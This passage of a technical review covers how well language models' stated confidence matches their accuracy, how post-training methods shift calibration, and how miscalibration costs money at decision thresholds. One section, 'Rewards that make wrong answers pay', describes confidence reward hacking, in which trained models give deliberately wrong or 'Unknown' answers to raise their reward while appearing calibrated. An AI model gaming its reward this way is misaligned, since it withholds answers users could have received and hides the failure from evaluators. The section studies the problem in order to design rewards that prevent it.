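Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval responses, and reasoning models in 61.1%. People round their probabilities in a similar way. This rounding seems specific to written numbers, since fewer than 1% of the token probabilities of GPT-4o and the two Llama models were multiples of 5%.

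Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain errors of 10 or 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every time and still had a lower ECE than any chat model. But rounding matters near certainty, because a model that uses only multiples of 5% can't state a value between 95% and 100%. Answers that are wrong once in 50 cases and answers that are wrong once in 500 both round to 100%, so the model can't separate them.

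### What fine-tuning data do to the curve

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. Its calibration then depends partly on how much of the data set's content the model had already learned.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions into known and unknown ones, based on how Llama 3 8B answered them before fine-tuning. They then built six training sets of equal size, with the share of known questions rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Calibration generally got worse as that share rose, both on similar questions and on two other question sets. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. The trend was the same in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

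The training records suggest that this happened because confidence on known questions kept growing after accuracy stopped rising, at about 200 training steps. By the end, the model's average confidence was above 85% in both its wrong and its right answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. This pattern fits log loss, which keeps falling as the model grows more confident in an answer it already gets right. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for high confidence on the known examples only, average ECE for Llama 3 8B fell by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

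Removing known questions from the data does not reliably improve calibration. Dropping a quarter of them improved it on one question set and worsened it on another. Unknown questions are also harder for the model, so the experiment changed the mix of difficulty as well as the share of known facts. It measured the probabilities of the model's output, which may behave differently from a confidence the model writes as a number.

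Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, found miscalibration with every learning method they tried when labelled examples were scarce. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixes of pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.8 on science tasks and −0.1 on commonsense tasks. Strict filtering for educational text could weaken this correlation while preserving or improving accuracy. Like AUROC, a correlation doesn't show whether confidence levels match actual accuracy.

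There is little controlled evidence on how the calibration curve changes when developers filter training examples for correctness, vary only their difficulty or include few near-certain cases. But simple arithmetic gives some reason for concern. If a model learns to state its confidence from examples whose answers are all correct, the accuracy in its training data is 100% at every confidence level. Developers also need many examples near certainty, because a few dozen can't show the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy.

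### Event forecasts near 0 and 1

Forecasting questions can test a model on events that happened after its training, so it can't have memorised the answers as it might with quiz questions. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet on future events. The models had no access to news or market prices. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated of the five.

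| Average probability given to "yes" | Share of events that happened | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19% | 36 |
| 15% | 19% | 32 |
| 25% | 33% | 42 |
| 36% | 35% | 31 |
| 44% | 33% | 36 |
| 57% | 35% | 34 |
| 64% | 72% | 29 |
| 75% | 54% | 24 |
| 85% | 69% | 16 |
| 95% | 70% | 20 |

The forecasts were too extreme at both ends. If the probabilities had been right, about two of the 36 events with the lowest probabilities would have happened, but seven did. Among the 20 events with the highest probabilities, about one should have failed to happen, but six did. The more extreme probabilities carried no extra information in this sample, since events at 5% happened as often as events at 15%, and events at 95% about as often as those at 85%.

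The groups are small, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same 300 probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, half of the 0.120 measured for Claude Opus 4.5. Nel's curves for some of the other models have a more basic problem. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in its own answer, since it answered "no" to many questions and gave a number below 50% only once. The error rate among confident answers is easier to interpret. When the five models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

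Calibration was much better in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of about 0.04, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. But the models received recent news and those prices, so their forecasts started from a good estimate. The best and worst calibrated models differed mainly below 10% and above 90%, where o3, the best, was almost always right. Forecasts in these two bands were common, so they accounted for much of the difference in calibration between the models.

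Other studies disagree about the direction of the error. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. o3 was better calibrated when asked for a probability directly, but not when it had to make its prediction through a narrative. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in probabilities for football results, though several probability ranges were miscalibrated. It averaged the forecasts of seven models before plotting calibration curves, which can hide opposite errors in individual models.

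*LLM-SoccerArena* also asked each model how confident it was in its forecast as a whole. The favoured result occurred in 50% of matches in the least confident group of forecasts and 73% in the most confident group. This confidence rating helped to rank the forecasts, but it was not a calibrated probability of being right.

Averaging a model's forecasts can change its calibration curve. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) runs a model ten times on each question and combines the results. The combined forecasts tended to be too far from 0 and 1. Multiplying their log-odds by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.95 into 0.994, lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score is a poor test of whether the correction also helped near certainty, because moving a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999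 improves the score by only 0.00002.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, moved GPT-5.1's forecasts away from the middle in the same way, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The two results may differ because Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts. A single forecast contains random variation that can make it too extreme, while averaging removes much of this variation and pulls forecasts towards the middle. The studies also used different models and questions, which could also explain the difference.

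The subject of the questions also matters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from another prediction market, Polymarket, without giving them news or market prices. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had similar Brier scores, between 0.183 and 0.192. The scores varied more by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.129 on weather to 0.229 on geopolitics, though the geopolitics score rests on only 34 questions. Brier scores reflect discrimination as well as calibration, but these results suggest that a calibration curve measured on one subject may not apply to another.

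The wording of a question can change a model's forecast. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 20 percentage points. The same model could therefore have different calibration curves for the same events, depending on which question it was asked.

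## How post-training moves the calibration curve

Most of the models in these studies had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Preference optimisation trains it to favour one answer over another, and distillation trains it to copy the output of a teacher model. These methods reward different things, so they affect the calibration curve differently.

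### Imitation and the correctness reward

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of the training questions that look the same to the model. The model answers A with probability s. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers minimises log loss, which on these questions averages

−[0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1 − s)]

and is lowest at s = 0.6. In general, the expected log loss is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of difference that is zero only if their probabilities are the same. Imitation therefore rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its data. These are useful as confidence only if the questions it meets later have right answers in similar proportions.

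Reinforcement learning often uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a type of question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right 60% of the time, a model that answers A with probability s has an expected reward of 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s. This is highest at s = 1, so training pushes the token probability of A towards 1, although A is right only 60% of the time.

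This reward ignores any confidence the model states. A right answer earns 1 whether the stated confidence is 60% or 99%. Because the reward doesn't push stated confidence to match accuracy, it can stay where earlier training left it or drift. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the correctness reward answered 63% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same ECE. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six unfamiliar question sets, ECE rose from 0.40 before this training to 0.46 after it.

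### Three methods on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B in three ways on examples from the same tasks. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of several attempts at the same question. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

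They read confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state a number. For tasks with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over seven test sets.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
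| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO didn't raise ECE. The starting model's developers had already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration in a badly calibrated model, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning worsens calibration in a well-calibrated one.

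Xie and colleagues also report confidence and accuracy for ten equal groups, sorted by confidence. These are some of the groups for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when the models answered from memory.

| Tenth of the answers | Fine-tuning: confidence | Right | GRPO: confidence | Right | DPO: confidence | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st (lowest) | 0.12 | 5% | 0.00 | 14% | 0.00 | 14% |
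| 3rd | 0.23 | 15% | 0.00 | 17% | 0.00 | 18% |
| 5th | 0.46 | 44% | 0.01 | 44% | 0.29 | 42% |
| 6th | 0.64 | 64% | 0.96 | 67% | 1.00 | 62% |
| 8th | 0.86 | 91% | 1.00 | 89% | 1.00 | 87% |
| 10th (highest) | 0.94 | 98% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.00 | 88% |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. This happens because the training included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, with a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No". The best policy is then to always say "Yes" if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and always say "No" otherwise, as in the example with A and B.

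DPO produces a similar jump by a different route. Its loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × D)

where D is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and β is a constant, here 0.05. If "Yes" is the preferred reply in 60% of similar cases, the average loss is lowest when β × D for "Yes" equals the log-odds of 0.60, which is 0.41. The log-odds of "Yes" then have to rise by 0.41/0.05 = 8.1, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to 0.9997. If "Yes" is preferred in only 40% of cases, they fall by the same amount. A small β therefore turns modest differences in the data into near certainty.

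The fine-tuned model has the opposite fault on TriviaQA. Its confidence is about seven to nine points too high in the four lowest groups and three to five points too low in the four highest. It was trained and tested on the same kinds of tasks, so these results don't show how well its calibration would carry over to new ones.

### Copying a teacher that has seen the answer

In some forms of distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the student is given only the question while the teacher is also given extra material, such as a worked solution. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, including the probabilities of the tokens that state its confidence. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with the solution and 50% without it, a stated confidence of 95% is accurate for the teacher but 45 percentage points too high for the student.

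*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods, SDFT and SDPO. The table shows average stated confidence, with the excess over accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, use of software tools | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
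| Olmo 3 7B, science questions | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo 3 7B, use of software tools | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

Distillation reduced overconfidence in all eight comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes overconfidence worse. Confidence, already close to its maximum, rose each time, but accuracy rose more.

The proposed fix keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each training question several times without help, and the share of right answers becomes the confidence it learns to state. About eight attempts per question were enough. However, so few attempts give a coarse target near certainty, since a student that gets a question right 95% of the time will get all eight attempts right in two-thirds of cases.

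With this change, SDFT left Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool use only 0.7 points below its accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.228. Overconfident bins contributed about 0.11 to the ECE and underconfident bins about 0.12, so their errors almost cancelled in the average. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 68 questions, so part of this measured miscalibration is probably due to chance.

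Post-training also affects how well confidence ranks answers, and which method does best depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from a larger model on mathematics problems. It measured confidence by how strongly the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options, so the results concern ranking, not the calibration of stated numbers. Before any reasoning, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.64. The reinforcement-learning model scored 0.32, meaning it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

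The order changed after the reasoning. Voting among only the most confident tenth of the attempts, instead of all of them, raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the other two models' accuracy by about five points.

### Rewarding the stated number

A developer can make the stated confidence part of the reward. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the correctness reward:

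R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The paper proves two guarantees that follow from this expression. First, for any answer, the reward is highest when the model states q = p. Second, the reward at q = p is p², so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. Both guarantees describe the highest possible reward, which training may not reach.

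The researchers trained the same base model with RLCR and with the plain correctness reward, then compared the results. One set of experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs, so that some questions were much more uncertain than others. Another set used mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
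| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on new tasks, but it remained above 0.20, which is still large. On those tasks the model also gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other, so their confidences added up to more than 1.

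RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but the reward mattered more than this analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, while the model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE of 0.34 even when told to include it.

Other methods besides reinforcement learning can also produce this improvement on familiar tasks. A separate model, trained with log loss to judge the first model's answers, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the right labels are known, training directly on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum as a calibration reward, without the random variation of reinforcement learning. Prompting can help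 too. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), asking models to reason step by step lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.166, and also showing them a scored record of their own earlier guesses lowered it to 0.130.

RLCR's effect on accuracy is disputed. In the original experiments, it lowered accuracy by less than a point on the tasks it was trained for, but Zhang and colleagues found accuracy four to nine points lower with RLCR than with a plain correctness reward. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% with RLCR and 74.5% with the plain reward. Zhang and colleagues used different models and tasks, and were comparing RLCR with their own method.

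### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Small changes to the RLCR reward can break its second guarantee. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study all rewards that pay f(c) for a right answer with stated confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². A model that is right with probability p and says so earns, on average,

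V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

If V falls anywhere as p rises, the model can increase its reward by giving more wrong answers. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right, but V(0.2) is higher than V(0.4). It can give its best answer half the time and gibberish the other half, and always state 20% confidence. It is right 20% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it earns a higher reward. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

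Doubling the penalty in RLCR is enough to make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt on some questions. In this version, called Brier-2, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of V(p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.50. On a question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 scores almost exactly 0. Another version, Log-1, replaces the squared error with log loss, so the reward at confidence c is f(c) = 1 + ln c for a correct answer and g(c) = ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under Log-1, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on every question with less than a 65% chance of success.

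Tan and colleagues derive conditions that rule this out. Stating the true probability must be optimal, which requires

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c

for every c. This is the equation for a proper loss with the signs reversed, and the common value is the threshold weight ω(c), which must never be negative. The slope of V then turns out to be f(p) − g(p), so V never falls if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this at the bottom of the range, where f(0) must be at least g(0).

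RLCR only just passes, because both values are 0. Brier-2 fails because it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log-1 fails because ln c has no lower limit. Multiplying its logarithms by about a fifth limits the problem to confidences below 1/203, which is lower than any the models could state in the experiments. With that change, accuracy stayed close to accuracy under the correctness reward.

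The same family of rewards follows from a quiz with abstention, of a kind that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed for testing language models. A right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose many such quizzes have different thresholds t with weights w(t), and a model with confidence c answers in those where t is below c. Its total rewards are

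f(c) = ∫₀^c w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀^c w(t) t/(1 − t) dt

The slope of f is w by this formula and (1 − c)ω(c) by the condition above, so

w(t) = (1 − t) ω(t)

The factor 1 − t arises because the quiz and the decisions behind ω scale their stakes differently. The quiz always gives 1 for a right answer, so the penalty for a wrong one grows without limit as t approaches 1, while the two penalties in each decision behind ω add up to 1. Weighting all quizzes equally therefore concentrates ω near certainty, with a weight of 10 at t = 0.90 and 100 at t = 0.99.

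### Which questions the models gave up on

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. The table gives accuracy on two of their four data sets. Brier-1 is the RLCR reward.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 95.4% | 75.5% | 32.3% |
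| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 74.8% | 31.2% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 95.3% | 75.2% | 31.9% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 93.9% | 69.8% | 27.5% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, which is also missing some paragraphs, the model trained with Brier-2 lost 16% of its right answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. With Log-1 it lost more at every difficulty level, as the higher break-even point suggests. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Such answers are perfectly calibrated, so a reliability diagram would not reveal the problem.

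The incentive doesn't always take effect. On BigMath, Brier-2 barely lowered accuracy, even on the hard questions, where the model's average chance of success was well below 50%. But on DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, both Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that meets them, the Brier–log hybrid, lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points compared with the correctness reward.

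### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Among rewards that don't encourage giving up, some penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues arrange eight of them on a spectrum. Their "Overconfidence-k" rewards have a threshold weight proportional to 1/(1/k + c), which falls as confidence rises. Their "Underconfidence-k" rewards have a threshold weight proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c), which rises with confidence. The Brier–log hybrid, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), is the limit of the "Underconfidence-k" rewards and is also the reward from equally weighted quizzes. The table gives ω for six of the eight.

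| Reward | ω at 0.10 | ω at 0.50 | ω at 0.90 | ω at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Brier-1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Like any proper loss, the hybrid penalizes an error only at the thresholds between the true and the stated probability. If ω rises with confidence, those thresholds carry more weight for an overstatement than for an equal understatement. For example, if the true probability is 0.70, stating 0.90 adds 0.130 to the expected loss under the hybrid, while stating 0.50 adds 0.047. Under Brier-1, either error adds 0.040.

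Tan and colleagues measured calibration bias (accuracy minus average confidence) for three small models on up to four data sets, and the trained models mostly followed the predicted order. Models trained for correctness only were the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink towards the other end of the spectrum. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted replies lowered the measured accuracy.

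### Does the weight decide where calibration is good?

These results support the idea that the shape of the reward affects the average direction of the error. A stronger claim is that the reward's weight determines which part of the confidence range is well calibrated. Average bias is not enough to test this claim, because opposite errors at different confidence levels cancel out, as they did after the corrected distillation on tool use.

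The spectrum varies both the shape and the strength of the incentive. At a true probability of 0.70, Overconfidence-1000 penalises a stated 0.90 by 0.004 and a stated 0.50 by 0.006, about a tenth and a seventh of the Brier-1 penalties. A model that was overconfident before training might stay so because the reward hardly penalises errors in either direction, not because it penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence.

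The most direct evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' ten-bin calibration plots for four of the rewards on BigMath. Qwen 2.5 3B was clearly overconfident with the correctness reward, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with Brier-1 and the hybrid. If the weight determined where calibration is good, the hybrid should be visibly better calibrated than Brier-1 near certainty, where its weight is up to 50 times as large. The plots show no clear advantage there, though a top bin that runs from 0.9 to 1.0 could hide one. The similarity also fits the theory that flexible models can reach the true probabilities under any strictly proper loss.

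The groups Xie and colleagues reported don't support the stronger claim either. Log loss has its largest weights near 0 and 1, yet on TriviaQA the fine-tuned model's confidence was most accurate in the middle. At 0.46 and 0.64, it was within two points of the model's accuracy. On BoolQ, the error was below three points in all ten groups. But Xie and colleagues didn't train the same model with a second proper loss, so the TriviaQA pattern may come from the questions or from the short training.

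A better test would be to train the same model separately with several rewards that have similar overall strength but put their weight on different parts of the probability range, and compare the calibration errors within intervals chosen in advance. The interval near certainty would need the most data, because distinguishing 99% accuracy from 98% takes well over a thousand answers at that confidence level for each reward.

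## What a local error costs at a decision threshold

The same calibration error can be harmful in one application and harmless in another, depending on the decision threshold, which is the probability at which the best action changes. The losses from the possible actions determine that threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a company's model estimates the probability p that an answer will cause harm if a customer receives it. A human review costs C and always prevents the harm, while a harmful answer sent without review costs L. Reviewing an answer costs C whatever happens, and skipping the review costs pL on average. Review is cheaper when pL is greater than C, so the threshold is

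t = C/L

If a review costs 1 and a harm costs 100, the company should review every answer with more than a 1% probability of harm, even though about 99 out of 100 answers near that threshold are harmless. If reviewers caught only 80% of the harms, reviewing a harmful answer would save 80 on average, and the threshold would rise to 1.25%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the threshold for any choice between two actions as t = a/(a + b), where a is the extra cost of acting when the event doesn't happen and b is the extra cost of not acting when it does. In the review example, a = C and b = L − C, because the company pays for the review even when it finds a harm, so the formula again gives C/L. Doubling both a and b leaves the threshold unchanged but doubles the cost of each wrong decision.

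### When a wrong probability changes the decision

The company doesn't know p. It knows only the stated probability q, and among the cases with that stated probability a share r = r(q) would cause harm. If q is below t and r is above it, the company skips the review and pays rL per case on average, when it could have paid C, which equals tL. If q is above t and r is below it, the company pays tL when it could have paid rL. Therefore

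extra cost per case = L × |r − t| if q and r lie on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of the formula, with a + b in place of L. The formula doesn't include the size of the calibration error, |q − r|. The table applies the formula to groups of 10,000 cases with C = 1, L = 100 and t = 1%.

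| Stated | True | Error in points | Company's action | Cost | Cost of the best action | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3% | 2.5 | Skip | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7 | Skip | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4 | Skip | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 | Review | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 30% | 20 | Review | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

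In the first row, 300 of the unreviewed answers cause harm, costing 30,000. Reviewing all of them would have cost 10,000. The error in the last row is eight times as large but adds no cost, because the company should review those answers at either 30% or 50%.

When the threshold is low, understating a probability can do much more harm than overstating it. A needless review loses at most C, or 1 per case, while a skipped review can lose up to L − C, or 99 per case.

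Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the best decision for each case. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 answers a 0.5% probability of harm, and 0.5% of them are harmful, but 9,000 have a 0.1% risk and 1,000 have a 4.1% risk. Skipping all the reviews costs 5,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 riskier answers would cost 1,900, including the harms among the other 9,000. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation within such a group the grouping loss. A correction that uses only the stated probability can't remove it, because all 10,000 answers have the same stated probability.

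### Why ECE is a poor guide

A model can have a low ECE and still cause expensive decisions. Suppose the company has 100,000 answers. The model correctly gives 90,000 of them a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It gives the other 10,000 a 0.5% chance, but 3% of them are harmful. The ECE is only 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. The company reviews nothing because both stated probabilities are below its review threshold, and the 390 harmful answers cost it 39,000. Reviewing the 10,000 misjudged answers would have reduced the total cost to 19,000.

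ECE does limit the average extra cost to at most L × ECE, because when t lies between q and r, the distance from r to t can't exceed the distance from r to q. Rossellini and colleagues prove this bound for any correction of the stated probabilities. Since L = C/t, the bound equals C × ECE/t. At a threshold of 1%, an ECE of 0.01 allows an extra cost of up to C per case, as much as reviewing everything. The language models trained with calibration rewards had an ECE of 0.03 at best, so an ECE that is good for a language model is little guide to the extra cost at a threshold this low.

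A high ECE can be harmless. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the others. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% still makes the best choice every day, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

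A harmless error of this kind can still make a budget wrong. In the last row of the table, the company expects its reviewers to find 5,000 harmful answers, but they find 3,000. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such surprises from regrets, which are losses that a different decision would have avoided. A perfectly calibrated model causes neither. A company that also uses the probabilities to forecast its costs or decide how many reviewers to hire therefore needs better calibration than the review decision alone requires.

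### One model, several thresholds

Some decisions have a different threshold for each case. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a payment of x dollars earns 0.02x if it is legitimate and loses x if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above

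t = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above |
| --- | --- |
| $20 | 34% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

Suppose the model assigns a 5% probability of fraud to a group of payments of which 3% are fraudulent. This error makes the bank wrongly refuse only payments between about $580 and $1,770, whose thresholds lie between 3% and 5%. The bank would approve smaller payments and refuse larger ones at either probability. It needs good calibration over the whole range of thresholds that its customers' payments produce.

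Nel's prediction-market test of Claude Opus 4.5, which found an ECE of 0.120, shows how much the threshold can matter for a real model. The next table applies the cost formula to the test's ten groups of forecasts, with costs scaled so that a + b = 1.

| Decision threshold | Forecasts on the wrong side | Extra cost per forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Stated 5%, happened 19% | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | None | 0 |
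| 0.50 | Stated 57%, happened 35% | 0.017 |
| 0.60 | Stated 75%, happened 54% | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | Stated 95%, happened 70% | 0.013 |

At each of these thresholds, the extra loss is at most about a seventh of the ECE, because most of the errors don't change the decision. These losses are rough estimates because the groups are small. They also tend to be too high, because the same outcomes determine both which action looks best and how much better it looks.

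A decision with more than two possible actions can have several thresholds. Suppose the company can also run an automatic check that costs 0.20 and prevents half of the harms. Skipping both costs an average of 100p, the check costs 0.20 + 50p and a full review costs 1. The company should run the check when p is between 0.4% and 1.6%, and order a full review when p is higher. If answers have a stated probability of 0.3% and a true one of 3%, the company skips both and pays an average of 3 per case, when a full review would have cost 1. The error crosses both thresholds, and the extra cost of 2 is made up of 1.3 from the lower one and 0.7 from the upper one. If the stated probability had been 1%, the company would have run the check and the extra cost would have been only 0.7.

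How much calibration matters also depends on whether the decision rule uses the stated probabilities or only their order. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models across misclassification costs that imply thresholds c spread evenly from 0 to 1. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent within each class, ranked cases better than a decision tree (AUROC 0.79 against 0.67) but had a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24).

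| Where the cut-off is set | Average loss, naive Bayes | Average loss, decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always at 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that a share c of the cases lies below it | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Using c as the cut-off assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate, and the decision tree does better under this rule. The last rule uses only the order of the probabilities, and under it naive Bayes has the lowest loss in the table. Naive Bayes gave poor probabilities, but their order contained enough information to make better decisions than the tree. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it is a reasonable summary for a rule that assumes the probabilities are accurate when the threshold is not known in advance.

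One model can serve many decision thresholds without much more training data than it would need for one. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) study models whose predictions must do nearly as well, for every loss in a broad class, as the best of a given set of alternatives. They show that this takes close to the amount of data needed for a single loss. Their method requires only a weaker property than full calibration, one they prove is equivalent to limiting the errors on the two sides of every possible threshold.

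### Calibration decision loss

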